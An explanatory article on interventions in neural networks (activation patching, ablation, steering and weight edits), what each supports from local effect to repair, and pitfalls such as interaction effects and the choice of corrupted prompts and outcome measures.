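# What interventions on located parts of a neural network can show: local effect, control, editing and repair

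## What it means to intervene on a located component

A located intervention is a deliberate change to one identified part of a neural network while the rest of the network runs as usual. Researchers use such interventions to find out which parts of a language model matter for a given behaviour, and increasingly to change that behaviour. This work is part of mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain how trained networks compute their outputs. Developers design only the training process, which produces the computation, so no specification lists which part handles grammar or holds the location of the Space Needle. Researchers therefore have to change parts of the network and observe the output.

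When intervening on a part changes the output, three possible conclusions each need different evidence: that the part produces the behaviour, that it can be used to control the behaviour, and that it can be used to fix the behaviour.

Subject-verb agreement in English illustrates the differences well. After "The key to the cabinets", the next word should be "is", because the verb agrees with "key" even though the nearer noun, "cabinets", is plural. Language models usually get this right. The example is convenient for experiments because the correct answer is always clear, and replacing "key" with "keys" changes it to "are".

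### From tokens to a prediction

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a vector, a long list of numbers, for each one. In pythia-1b, a small open model popular with interpretability researchers, each vector has 2,048 numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 16 of them in pythia-1b. Each layer computes something from the current vector and adds the result back in:

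new state = old state + attention output + MLP output

This running sum is the residual stream, and each token position has its own. The survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the residual stream as a central "highway" for information.

Attention heads move information between positions. For each position, a head computes how much weight to give every earlier position, mixes the vectors at those positions in those proportions, transforms the mixture and adds it to the stream. Only attention can carry information about "key" to the end of the sentence, where the model predicts the verb. MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers, also called feed-forward layers, work on one position at a time. Each layer consists of neurons (8,192 in pythia-1b). A neuron computes a single number from the stream, called its activation, multiplies a fixed vector by that number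 and adds the result to the stream.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector by a matrix to get a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A standard formula turns the logits into probabilities. The logit of "is" minus the logit of "are" equals the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, so it measures how likely the model makes the singular verb relative to the plural. *Beyond Patching* (2026), a paper on finding circuits (groups of components that jointly produce a behaviour), uses this difference to score the simplest version of the task, "The author" against "The authors".

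Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024), in *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages*, traced how Google's Gemma 2B model makes verbs agree with their subjects. The seventh attention head in layer 13 adds a vector to the last position, and this vector differs mainly along one axis depending on whether the subject is singular or plural. A neuron in the same layer's MLP responds to that axis. Positive activation of the neuron raises the logits of "are" and "were", and negative activation raises those of "is" and "has".

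An intervention can change a model's weights or its activations. Weights are numbers that training sets and that stay the same for every input, while activations are numbers the model computes afresh for each input. A change to an activation disappears when the run ends, but a change to a weight affects every later run. A component is any identified part one can change: a layer, a head, a neuron, a set of weights, or a direction, which is a fixed pattern across all the numbers in a vector. Directions are popular partly because single neurons tend to respond to several unrelated things, as Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) note in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*.

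### Four interventions

**Activation patching** copies an internal state from one run of the network into another. A researcher runs the model on "The keys to the cabinet", saves the output of one head, then runs the model on "The key to the cabinet" and replaces that head's output with the saved one. Everything downstream then computes from the transplanted value. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) reports this intervention on a single head in pythia-1b. The log-probability of the correct verb minus that of the wrong one averaged 3.48 before the patch and −1.25 after it, so the model's preference reversed. Changing the noun itself takes the difference to −3.48, so the one head accounts for 68% of the full swing.

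**Ablation** removes a component's contribution by replacing its output with zero, an average or a value from another input. If the average comes from equal numbers of singular and plural sentences, the head's output stays a normal size but no longer depends on the subject's number. When Yao and colleagues replaced the same head's output with its average, the gap fell by two thirds, from 3.48 to 1.15, but the model still preferred the right verb on average.

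**Steering** adds a direction v to the internal state h, or subtracts it, while the network runs. The state becomes h + αv, where α sets the strength. Ferrando and Costa-jussà took the singular–plural axis they had found with English sentences and added it to the head's output on Spanish ones, which flipped the verbs from singular to plural. Schiffman (2026), in *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, used a variant that reflects the state to the opposite side of such an axis. On the prompt "The key next to the cabinets", the reflection cut the probability of "is" from 0.51 to 0.01 and raised that of "are" from 0.06 to 0.75.

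**A weight edit** changes the model's stored numbers. For example, a researcher could reverse the fixed vector that the Gemma neuron adds, so that plural subjects push the logits towards "is". The other three interventions last for one run, but this edit would apply to every sentence the model processed afterwards, including ones the researcher never tested.

### Five claims of rising strength

Suppose a researcher patches the head and "is" turns into "are". Any of the following claims might end up in the paper:

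1. Changing this part changes this output (a local effect).
2. The network ordinarily uses this part for the behaviour (localisation).
3. Changing the part controls the behaviour, on new inputs and at a known cost (control).
4. Changing it alters one thing and leaves the rest alone (a clean edit).
5. Changing it repairs a fault, across all the cases where the fault occurs and without spoiling answers that were already right (repair).

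A local effect is easy to produce. The logits come from a sum, so a researcher can add a large enough vector pointing towards "are" to the output of almost any head in the last layer and get "are", even if that head's output on ordinary sentences has nothing to do with grammatical number. The experiment shows that the site connects to the output, but it is very little evidence of what normally happens there. The evidence that the pythia-1b head normally contributes to agreement is better, because removing its usual output also hurts agreement. Even then, its contribution may depend on the sentence. Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues (2021) found in *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models* that GPT-2 handles agreement through two distinct mechanisms, one of which is active only when the subject and verb are adjacent. A component that produces agreement in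 "The key is" may therefore contribute little in "The key to the cabinets is".

Changing a correctly located component may still fail to control the network's output, because a network may use several parts for the same job. Pythia-1b has a second, weaker head that also carries the subject's number. If the rest of the network favours "is" strongly enough in a sentence, changing the main head reduces the margin for "is" but doesn't change the verb. *Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing* (2023) reports a more extreme case, in which a search found no circuit whose ablation substantially lowered agreement performance. Its tentative explanation is that several circuits compute the subject's number redundantly.

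*Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar, 2026) gives the clearest demonstration that locating a decision in a network doesn't guarantee control over it. It studies worked solutions in which a model writes a plus for a minus, or the reverse, and gets everything else right. It applies the same localisation and steering procedures to five models on two tasks. In all five, the decision appears late in the network, but the share of errors that steering could flip ranged from 4% to 93%. Steering had little effect on Phi-4, although the decision was located as clearly there as in any other model. About 15 of Phi-4's layers write the sign, with large margins, so subtracting one direction leaves much of the signal in place.

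Schiffman's experiments show that an intervention can control a model's output without being a clean edit. He found his axis by measuring only "is", "are", "was" and "were", then applied the reflection while models wrote freely. GPT-2 Medium produced "all men is created equal", which is the intended effect. Llama 3.1 produced "artificial intelligence have already made great strides", although "have" was not one of the target verbs. Schiffman reads this as evidence that the axis represents grammatical number in general, which seems right. But for someone who wanted to change only "is" and "are", the change to "have" would be a failure. A permanent weight change along that axis would presumably affect just as many other verbs.

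Correcting one output does not repair a model if the fault affects other sentences too. Suppose a model used to continue "The key to the cabinets" with "are", and an edit changes this to "is" without changing any other output. Yao and colleagues report that the fully trained pythia-1b gets 94.8% of sentence pairs right, and that its errors occur where a noun of the opposite number stands between subject and verb. An edit that fixes only the cabinets sentence would not correct the same error after "The label on the bottles". Pushing all such sentences towards "is" would correct both, but it would also break "The keys to the cabinet are". Agarwal and colleagues found the same trade-off. On one task, subtracting a "minus" direction from Llama 3.3 flipped 13 of 14 wrongly written minus signs, but subtracting the same amount also broke answers in which the minus was correct.

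An early experiment on agreement came closer to repair. In *Under the Hood*, Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018) adjusted the internal state of an LSTM, a type of network that preceded transformers, just after the subject of each sentence. This raised its accuracy on long-distance agreement from 78.1% to 85.4%, with no sign of strong disruption to its other predictions. The improvement is good evidence that the state influences the verb. However, the method is limited as a repair because they computed each adjustment from the correct answer for that sentence, which isn't available when a model is in use.

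The five claims can be ranked by ambition, but a more ambitious claim does not always imply the less ambitious ones. For example, a large steering vector may control the verb through a route that the network never uses for ordinary sentences, which would be control without localisation. A successful change therefore does not prove that the researcher found the right place, although much of the field has treated it as proof.

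### Where "locate, then change" came from

The modern form of the method dates from *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020), in which Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues borrowed a technique from causal inference. In their illustration, a drug causes headaches, patients take aspirin for them, and the aspirin also affects the outcome. Mediation analysis measures how much of the drug's effect runs through the aspirin. Vig and colleagues put network components in the place of the aspirin and studied gender bias. After "The nurse said that", their example model gave "she" a probability of 22.4% and "he" 3.1%. With "man" in place of "nurse", "he" rose to 31.5% and "she" fell to 2.4%. They then kept "nurse" in the sentence, set one component to the value it would have had with "man", and measured how much the balance between "she" and "he" shifted. On a related test with pronouns,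 changing 10 of the 144 attention heads in the smallest standard GPT-2 matched the effect of changing all of them. Finlayson and colleagues applied the method to the choice between "is" and "are" the following year.

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) turned this way of measuring into a way of choosing where to edit. Its causal tracing runs a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" normally, runs it again with noise added to the subject so that the model loses the answer, and then restores one internal state at a time to see which brings "Seattle" back. The strongest early site was in the middle layers, at the last token of the subject's name, where MLP layers dominated. Meng and colleagues then used a method called ROME to change the weights of an MLP layer in that region, and the model placed the Space Needle in Paris. They took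 the success of the edit as support for the location they had found.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, found almost no relation between where causal tracing places a fact and where an edit to it works best. They also pointed out that a successful edit leaves questions open, such as whether the same change would have worked just as well elsewhere in the network.

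Researchers still commonly locate a component and then intervene on it, despite the objection to this approach. Zhang and colleagues organise more than 200 papers into a pipeline that treats localising as the diagnosis and steering as the intervention, and Agarwal and colleagues describe "find where, then intervene there" as a central working assumption of the field. *Predictive Memory Localization* (2026) suggests trying a small dose of the intervention first, which is easier than abandoning the approach. In its experiments, knowing the location added little to forecasts of how a later intervention would behave, while the response to a small trial dose predicted this much better.

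The difference between these claims matters for safety work. Sharkey and colleagues list among the field's goals monitoring AI systems for signs of dangerous cognition and editing their parameters to change what they do. An auditor who monitors one component for such signs depends on a demanding form of localisation, because an inactive component is no reassurance if the network can reach the same output by another route. Removing dangerous knowledge, such as how to make a pathogen more transmissible, requires an edit that works under every phrasing and leaves ordinary biology intact. Correcting a fault requires repair. A patch that changes "is" to "are" has so far established only a local effect.

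## Matching the claim to the question the experiment answers

"This head encodes number" is a typical sentence in interpretability papers, and no experiment can test it as it stands. "Encodes" could mean that a researcher can read the subject's number off the head's output, that changing the output changes the verb, or that carrying number is the head's job in the network. Each reading needs a different experiment. A testable version has to state which component the researcher changes, how, on which inputs, what outcome they measure and what they compare it with. The patching experiment that Yao and colleagues ran on pythia-1b fills in all five:

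| What to state | In the pythia-1b experiment |
|---|---|
| Component | One attention head |
| Change | Replace its output with its output on a sentence whose subject has the opposite number |
| Inputs | Pairs of English sentences that differ in the subject's number |
| Outcome | Log-probability of the correct verb minus that of the wrong one |
| Comparison | The same difference with no patch (3.48) and after changing the noun itself (−3.48) |

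Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, gives a general form for such scores:

recovery = (g_patched − g_base) / (g_donor − g_base)

Here g is the outcome, "base" is the run the researcher changes, and "donor" is the run that supplies the copied state. For the pythia-1b head, the ratio is (−1.25 − 3.48) / (−3.48 − 3.48), or 68%. Asiaee computes the ratio separately for each pair of prompts, sets values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1, and then averages. These choices affect what the score means. For example, a patch that overshoots the donor run's outcome gets the same score as one that matches it exactly.

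The average runs over a set of inputs and a set of interventions, so the claim should specify both. Asiaee shows how much the interventions matter by comparing a small network that classifies handwritten digits with a simplified version that keeps 256 of the 512 units in one layer. The test swaps some of the retained units' activations between two images, in both networks, and checks whether the networks still give the same answer. When each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, the best simplification agreed with the original 99% of the time. At 50%, it agreed only 69% of the time. A claim that the simplified network is faithful is therefore incomplete without the swap rate.

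### What the evidence can and cannot tell apart

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that interpretability researchers should state their claims in the vocabulary of causal inference. An estimand is the quantity that would answer the researcher's question if computed exactly. An estimator is a procedure that approximates it from data. An equivalence class is a set of hypotheses that the researcher cannot tell apart using their interactions with the model. An estimand is identifiable up to an equivalence class if it has the same value for every hypothesis within a class and different values for different classes. By estimating it, the researcher can learn which class is right, but not which hypothesis within that class.

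They illustrate this with two iron filings, one magnetised and one not. Looking at them and weighing them, however carefully, will never reveal the difference, but a magnet will reveal it at once.

The agreement head has the same problem. It may send forward only the subject's number, or it may copy the noun itself, "key" or "keys", and later layers may work out the number. Swapping "key" for "keys" could reverse the verb in either case, so both hypotheses are in the same equivalence class for this experiment. Running ten thousand more sentences of the same kind would make the 68% more precise but would not show which hypothesis is right. Asiaee makes the same distinction between estimation and identification, and says that his confidence intervals help only with estimation.

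### Association, intervention and counterfactual

Joshi and colleagues sort claims by the three levels of computer scientist Judea Pearl's hierarchy: association, intervention and counterfactual. Evidence at one level does not by itself support a claim at a higher one. Sentiment, meaning whether a text is positive or negative, can illustrate the levels.

At the level of association, the researcher only observes. Suppose they record a model's layer 12 activations as it reads reviews labelled by sentiment, then train a simple classifier (a probe) to predict the labels from the activations, and it is right 92% of the time on new reviews. They can claim that sentiment is decodable from layer 12, but not that the model represents or computes sentiment there, because the rest of the network may never use the information. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues,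 2026) cites earlier experiments in which a probe's accuracy did not track how much the information mattered to the model's behaviour.

At the level of intervention, the researcher sets an activation h to a chosen value h′ and compares the resulting distribution of outputs y, written p(y | do(h := h′)) in Pearl's notation, with the ordinary distribution p(y). If subtracting a direction at layer 12 makes the model's summaries of the reviews more negative, the researcher can claim that this change has this effect on these reviews. The result doesn't show that the direction is the model's sentiment mechanism, or that subtracting it would have the same effect on sarcastic tweets.

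A counterfactual claim is about one particular run. For example, if a model read a review and answered "positive", the claim might be that it would have answered "negative" had layer 12 been different in a stated way. An average effect can't settle this, because an intervention that turns fifty positive answers negative and fifty negative answers positive changes all hundred answers but leaves the overall proportion the same. Rerunning the model on the same review with the stated change to layer 12 settles the question for that run, but extending the answer to other reviews takes further evidence.

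The field also uses "counterfactual" in another way, which causes confusion. In *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, a counterfactual intervention is activation patching, which sets a component to the value it would have had on a different input. The word describes where the new value comes from, and a researcher can use such a patch to estimate an average effect or examine a single run.

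### Can anyone verify a counterfactual?

Joshi and colleagues say that counterfactual claims "remain largely unverifiable without controlled supervision". They base this on Pearl's three-step method for answering counterfactual questions, which is to infer the unobserved background factors from what actually happened (abduction), change the variable of interest (action), and work out the result with those background factors held fixed (prediction). They imagine a model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and ask what it would have output if layer 5 had held the values it takes on "The Colosseum is in". They say activation patching carries out the action but lacks the structural model that abduction and prediction need.

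That is a serious obstacle in medicine. Suppose someone took an aspirin and their headache went away. Whether it would have gone away anyway depends on facts about their body that nobody recorded, and nobody can go back and repeat the morning without the aspirin.

But a neural network can be rerun. Asiaee notes that there is no extra randomness inside the network, so a fixed input and a fixed intervention determine every activation and the output. If the model picks its words at random, the researcher can reuse the same random seed. There is then nothing left to infer in the abduction step, and the prediction step is just running the rest of the network. *The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026), for example, treats a multilayer perceptron as a deterministic causal model and uses counterfactuals about individual inputs to study how one neuron influences another. To answer the Eiffel Tower question,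 a researcher copies in the Colosseum values and reads the output, which might be "Rome" or might still be "Paris".

So Joshi and colleagues' claim is too strong for questions about activations in a model whose weights are available. They list as an open question when activation patching matches a true counterfactual, but it always does when the question specifies the prompt, the activation and the change made to it.

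The difficulty returns when the researcher describes the activation with a human concept, as in "Would the model still have recommended the film if it had taken the review as negative?" To run this experiment, the researcher has to choose a change to the activations that counts as "taking the review as negative, with everything else the same". Many different changes would lower the probe's sentiment reading by the same amount. Some might also alter the topic or the tone, and the changes needn't all produce the same recommendation.

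Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025) analyse this problem in general in *What is causal about causal models and representations?* A causal model makes testable predictions only once someone specifies which real actions count as which interventions in the model. Their example is total cholesterol, the sum of LDL and HDL. In a stylised version, the average heart disease score is 2 × LDL − HDL. Raising total cholesterol by one unit through LDL raises the score by 2, while doing so through HDL lowers it by 1. A model fitted to total cholesterol alone predicts a rise of 0.5. The question "what if total cholesterol were one unit higher?" has no single answer, because different actions can produce that increase and they affect the score differently.

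Jørgensen and colleagues treat neural networks as an unusual case, because at the level of neuron activations the network is itself a causal model and there seems to be no doubt about what counts as an intervention. There is no such agreement for "honesty", because developers could try to make a model more honest through several training methods, and people have no shared intuition about whether these are all the same intervention. They also warn against the temptation to accept an action as the intended intervention only when the result matches the prediction. A researcher who decides that a vector "really" changed sentiment only when the output changed as expected can never be proved wrong.

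Joshi and colleagues may be using the phrase "controlled supervision" to ask for the missing link between activations and concepts. They describe a method that can recover a concept such as sentiment if it varies independently of other concepts in the training data. If sentiment and topic always change together, the method cannot separate them. This is a good reason for caution about concepts, but it applies to average effects as much as to counterfactuals. The claim that changing sentiment changes the recommendation on average is just as ambiguous as a counterfactual claim until someone specifies the change.

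### Where claims outrun experiments

Even a well-specified experiment can support a weaker claim than the one in the paper's abstract. Joshi and colleagues catalogue the common gaps, one of which the agreement head illustrates. Patching in the plural output is sufficient to reverse the model's average preference, but this doesn't show that the head is necessary. When Yao and colleagues ablated the head, the model lost most of its margin but still preferred the right verb on average. Joshi and colleagues recommend both restoring a component in a disrupted run and disrupting it in a normal one. They class necessity as a counterfactual claim because it concerns what would have happened on a specific input. A researcher can check this prompt by prompt, provided they state what replaces the head's output, but the answer will still depend on how the rest of the network responds to the loss.

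Researchers also find "a circuit" and then call it "the circuit". Asiaee tested sets of attention heads in GPT-2 Small on sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the model should continue with "Mary". Restoring a set of 3 heads recovered 96.4% of the normal behaviour, and restoring a set of 13 recovered 97.2%. A researcher who tested only the smaller set could have mistaken it for the whole mechanism, even though the values copied into those three heads were computed in a normal run with the other heads working. A high recovery score shows that a set of heads is enough to restore the behaviour under this intervention. To call that set the only mechanism, a researcher also has to define what would count as a rival and rule the rivals out.

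A direction that steers a behaviour isn't necessarily the model's own representation of the concept. If adding αv to the activations makes text more positive as α grows, then v can be used to control sentiment. But v may also mix several concepts, or work through a mechanism the model doesn't normally use. Joshi and colleagues would want to see the direction work on other kinds of text, affect little besides sentiment, and combine predictably with other interventions. The name given to a direction also depends on the examples used to find it. If every honest answer in the data is also formal, "honesty" and "formality" fit the direction equally well, and telling them apart requires examples where the two differ.

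An effect measured on the tested prompts may also not hold for all prompts. An average over a mixed set of sentences can even fail to describe any sentence in the set. For example, the GPT-2 agreement mechanism works only when subject and verb are adjacent. If they were adjacent in half the test sentences, a component of the mechanism would show a moderate average effect, although its effect would be large in that half and close to zero in the other.

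### How common is the mismatch?

Joshi and colleagues ran a pilot study of how often papers claim more than their evidence supports. They took 186 claims from 50 papers on model internals, published between 2021 and 2026. Claude Opus 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, made the main set of annotations under human oversight. It read each paper, copied out the claims, and rated each claim's method and wording separately on the three-level scale. Probing counted as association, and patching, ablation and steering counted as intervention. For the wording, the codebook put "correlates with" at the lowest level, "mediates" in the middle, and "encodes", "computes" and "the circuit" at the top. A claim had a gap if its wording rated higher than its method.

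Of the 185 claims that could be scored, 53.5% were at a higher level than the experiment supported. Most of these were one level too high, typically a patching result described as "the circuit". Two levels too high were 12.4% of all scored claims, such as a probing result described as "the model encodes". Overstatement was almost as common in abstracts (53.3%) as elsewhere (52.9%), so a shortage of space doesn't explain it. Papers on finding circuits had the highest average rate, 64%, and applied papers the lowest, 35%.

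These figures are uncertain. Seven language models, including Opus 4.5 again, rated the same claims from a fixed prompt, and the share with a gap ranged from 34% to 66% depending on the model. Opus 4.5 found a gap in 41.9% of claims, almost 12 percentage points lower than in the main study. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, was 0.66 for the method ratings and 0.56 for the wording ratings. The wording ratings therefore fell below the threshold of 0.6 that Joshi and colleagues had set beforehand. All seven models gave the same wording rating to only 34% of claims. The models also share much of their training data, so they may agree because they share a bias. People checked 43 claims against the original papers and found that 84% needed no correction, but the study doesn't report how well people and models agree on the ratings.

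Another problem is that the scale's top level combines claims about what would have happened in one run with claims that a mechanism is unique or that a model represents a concept. In Pearl's hierarchy, only claims of the first kind are counterfactuals. The study also classifies its most important verb, "encodes", inconsistently. The codebook puts it at the top level, but the paper's checklist for researchers puts "X encodes Y" under association. Anyone who followed the checklist would find no gap in many of the claims that the codebook marks as two levels too high.

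Joshi and colleagues say that their study measures how a reader could take the wording, and that it isn't evidence that the findings are unreliable. One of the papers they used to calibrate the ratings was worded more strongly than its evidence supported, yet several groups have replicated its results. The coding also ignored hedges, so "may encode" counted as "encodes", and when they reclassified 12 claims whose gap came only from conventional phrasing, the share fell to 47%. The pilot is good evidence that strong verbs are common in this literature and that even careful readers disagree about what they mean, but quoting "half of all claims are overstated" as a measured rate would be a mistake.

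### Knowing that a component matters and knowing what it does

A researcher can word a claim about a component correctly and still not know what the component does. Hu and colleagues distinguish a component's causal relevance, which means that changing it changes the behaviour, from its causal role, which is the operation it performs. The same effect is often compatible with several roles.

Hu and colleagues take their main warning from neuroscience. When researchers temporarily silence one brain region in zebra finches, the birds' song is disrupted immediately. When they destroy the region permanently, the song suffers for a while and then recovers. This is because sudden silencing also disturbs the circuits downstream, so the immediate effect exaggerates the region's own contribution. Hu and colleagues see a parallel in language models, where later components can partly compensate for a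 removed attention head, by an amount that varies from input to input. In both cases, the measured effect combines what the part does with how the rest of the system reacts.

To find a component's role, Hu and colleagues advise stating the operation it supposedly performs and deriving predictions that a rival account would not share. These can concern where and when the effect should appear, and which downstream quantities should change or stay the same. For example, a researcher could test the two hypotheses about the agreement head by patching in its output from "The book next to the cabinets" while the model reads "The key next to the cabinets". Both subjects are singular, so the verb should stay "is" under either hypothesis. If the head sends only number, the rest of the network should barely change. If it copies the noun, later layers should receive "book" in place of "key", and words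 that go with books should become more likely further on. This patch would probably not affect the original outcome measure, but it could distinguish the two hypotheses, which the patch that turns "is" into "are" does not do.

Combining interventions can also show how components depend on one another. Hu and colleagues describe an experiment on mice that had to wait before making a movement. Neurons in both halves of a motor area were active during the wait, and this activity predicted the movement. When the experimenters briefly silenced one half, its activity pattern soon recovered. When they silenced both halves, the pattern did not recover before the wait ended. Together, the results suggest that either half can maintain the activity and restore it in the other. The first result alone might have suggested that the activity didn't depend on the silenced half at all.

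## Measuring what happens when a component is changed

Activation patching takes three runs of the model and a score. On a prompt about the Space Needle, the steps are:

1. Run the model on "The Space Needle is in the city of", save its internal states and record the probability of "Seattle". This is the clean run.
2. Change the input so that the model loses the answer, for example by adding noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle", and record the probability of "Seattle" again. This is the corrupted run.
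3. Run the corrupted input once more, but overwrite one component's state with the state saved from the clean run. Everything downstream computes from the copied state. This is the patched run.
4. Compare the probability of "Seattle" across the three runs.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for every component of interest.

The usual score is the fraction of the lost probability that the patch brings back:

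fractional effect = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

In an example from Hase and colleagues, the clean probability is 0.923 and the corrupted probability is 0.001. If copying one state raises the probability to 0.37, the fractional effect is (0.37 − 0.001) / (0.923 − 0.001), or 40%. Asiaee's recovery score is the same ratio, with the corrupted run as the base and the clean run as the donor.

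The effect of changing one component depends on what the others are doing, so the components' scores needn't add up to 100%. A score of 40% therefore doesn't mean that the component holds 40% of the fact.

### Restoring a state and damaging a state

The steps above restore a clean state in a corrupted run, which is called denoising. The opposite procedure, noising, copies a corrupted state into a clean run to measure how much of the answer disappears. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain that denoising tests whether a state is sufficient to bring the behaviour back, while noising tests whether it is necessary to keep it, so neither result implies the other.

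Two toy networks show why. Each has two components, A and B, and an output that is 1 when the answer is right and 0 when it is wrong. Both components are on in the clean run and off in the corrupted run. One network gives the right answer when either component is on, and the other only when both are.

| Network | Restore A in the corrupted run | Damage A in the clean run |
|---|---|---|
| Either A or B is enough | Output goes from 0 to 1 (effect 100%) | Output stays at 1 (effect 0%) |
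| Both A and B are needed | Output stays at 0 (effect 0%) | Output goes from 1 to 0 (effect 100%) |

A researcher who only damaged single components would conclude that neither A nor B matters in the "either" network, although nothing else produces the answer. Only restoring single components would lead to the same conclusion about the "both" network. In real transformers, some heads do the same job as each other and behave like the "either" network, while others need an earlier head's output and behave like the "both" network.

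When restored, a late component can score 100% even if most of the computation happens earlier. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with an invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the two words together by raising the logit of "Prize". Damaging the clean run shows that the two words, the head and the neuron are all necessary. If both words are replaced with random ones, restoring the head alone does nothing, because "Peace" is still missing. But restoring the neuron alone brings back "Prize", because its saved activation already reflects the head's output in the clean run. A late component can also score well by acting through a dormant pathway, a route that ordinary inputs do not use.

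It helps to run both tests, as Joshi and colleagues recommend, especially if the researcher also runs them on groups of components. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) scores sets of attention heads on removal and recovery together. Researchers can rarely test every group, though. The smallest standard GPT-2 has 144 attention heads, which form 10,296 pairs and nearly half a million sets of three.

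### Interaction effects

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, treat the disagreement between the two tests as a quantity worth measuring. They call it the interaction:

interaction = (effect of damaging) − (effect of restoring)

The effect of damaging a component is the clean outcome minus the outcome after the damage. The effect of restoring it is the outcome after the restoration minus the corrupted outcome. The interaction is the first effect minus the second. For component A, it is 0 − 1 = −1 in the "either" network and 1 − 0 = +1 in the "both" network. If the components' contributions simply added up, the two effects would be equal and the interaction would be zero.

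They measured it in GPT-2 Small on 1,000 pairs of prompts, using the same Mary-and-John task as Asiaee, in which the model should name the person who receives something. Each corrupted prompt had three unrelated names. The outcome was the logit of the right name minus that of the wrong one. One head, L9H9 (layer 9, head 9), belongs to a group called name movers, which copy the name they attend to into the output. Restoring L9H9 raised the outcome by 2.575, the largest effect of any head. Damaging the head lowered the outcome by only 0.294, the twelfth largest effect. The interaction was −2.281, almost as large as the effect of restoring the head.

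The opposite happened with nine other heads, which help to detect that one name occurs twice. Vaidyanathan and colleagues looked at the top 26 heads in each ranking, because the circuit that earlier researchers had worked out by hand contains 26. The top 26 by damage included all nine, but the top 26 by restoration included only one. These heads contribute only when other heads are active, so restoring one of them in an otherwise corrupted run has almost no effect. Anyone using a single ranking would have misjudged either the name movers or the heads that supply them.

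The tests disagree much more on some tasks than on others. For subject-verb agreement, where the two prompts differ by one word, the tests' rankings of GPT-2 Small's heads had a correlation of 0.996. For the Mary-and-John task, the correlation was 0.919 when the corrupted prompt swapped the names and 0.509 when it used unrelated names. It fell further in larger models, to 0.15 for the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 Medium and 0.10 for a task about completing a range of years in GPT-2 XL.

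A formula accounts for this pattern. If the outcome is a smooth function of the residual stream, then

interaction = δ_Mᵀ H̄ δ_B

Here δ_M is the change in the component's output between the two prompts, δ_B is the change in everything that bypasses the component, and H̄ is the average curvature of the outcome as a function of the stream. Similar prompts make both changes small. If the rest of the network is linear, the curvature is zero and the interaction disappears, however different the prompts are. The single-word agreement experiments are therefore an unusually favourable case, and we can't infer from their consistency how patching behaves elsewhere.

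Benchmarks can also be too easy. Researchers often test patching methods on small transformers that a compiler called Tracr builds from known programs, because the right answer is then known. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found essentially no interaction for any component in 99 of 129 such programs, so success on them may not show that a method can handle interactions.

Groups of heads also interact. Ablating the 26 heads of the circuit lowered the outcome by about 4.8, but ablating all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.7. Whether the other 118 heads help with the task depends on whether the circuit is intact. Removing them lowers the outcome by 1.44 when the circuit is intact, but raises it by 1.08 when the circuit has been ablated, because they then push the output towards the wrong name.

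Testing pairs of components would find some of these dependencies, but perhaps not all. In *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?*, Tomaszewski (2026) built a synthetic network with a known structure and trained a predictor on the results of removing its components one at a time and in pairs. The predictor identified redundant pairs well but did not reliably identify pairs that work only together.

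### Choices that change the result

The corrupted prompt determines which components patching can identify. In an example from Heimersheim and Nanda, patching between "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in" identifies components that handle the landmark, while patching between the first prompt and its Italian translation identifies components that track the language. Neither comparison would identify a component that does the same thing on both of its prompts, however important that component is.

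In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) made the first systematic comparison of these choices, on models of up to 6 billion parameters. On the Mary-and-John task, they missed most of the three name mover heads when they corrupted the second "John", but found all three with almost every technique when they instead corrupted the first mentions of both names.

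They also compared two ways to corrupt a factual prompt. Meng and colleagues' causal tracing adds random noise to the subject, while the other method substitutes a similar subject, such as "The Colosseum" for "The Eiffel Tower". On 145 pairs of prompts in GPT-2 XL, noise produced a clear peak in the MLP layers around layer 16, but the peak was hardly noticeable with substitution. Across their settings, the peak was two to five times higher with noise.

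Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise disrupts the model's mechanisms as well as removing information. In clean runs of the Mary-and-John task, an average of 0.58 of the name movers' attention went to the right name. Under noise, their attention was split between the two names, 0.26 and 0.21. Restoring the heads that normally direct the name movers recovered the behaviour completely after a substitution (a score of 1.04) but only about half of it after noise (0.49). These results are decent evidence of such disruption, but they don't show that noise always exaggerates localisation. On some arithmetic tasks in another model, GPT-J, substitution gave the sharper peak.

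The most similar prompt available isn't always the best substitute either. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that swapping the two names, rather than using unrelated ones, made the two tests agree but pushed four of the nine repeat-detecting heads out of the top 26. Those four heads contribute almost entirely through interaction, which the swap suppresses.

The outcome measure matters because probability is not proportional to the logits. Heimersheim and Nanda note that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. Probability also can't fall below zero, which hides components that push towards the wrong answer. In the Space Needle example, where the corrupted probability is 0.001, even a patch that reduced the probability of "Seattle" to zero would score only −0.1%. Zhang and Nanda saw this on the Mary-and-John task, where two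 heads in GPT-2 Small work against the right name. When the corrupted prompt used three unrelated names, the probability of the right name was already 0.0005, so measuring probability detected neither head, although the logit difference still detected them.

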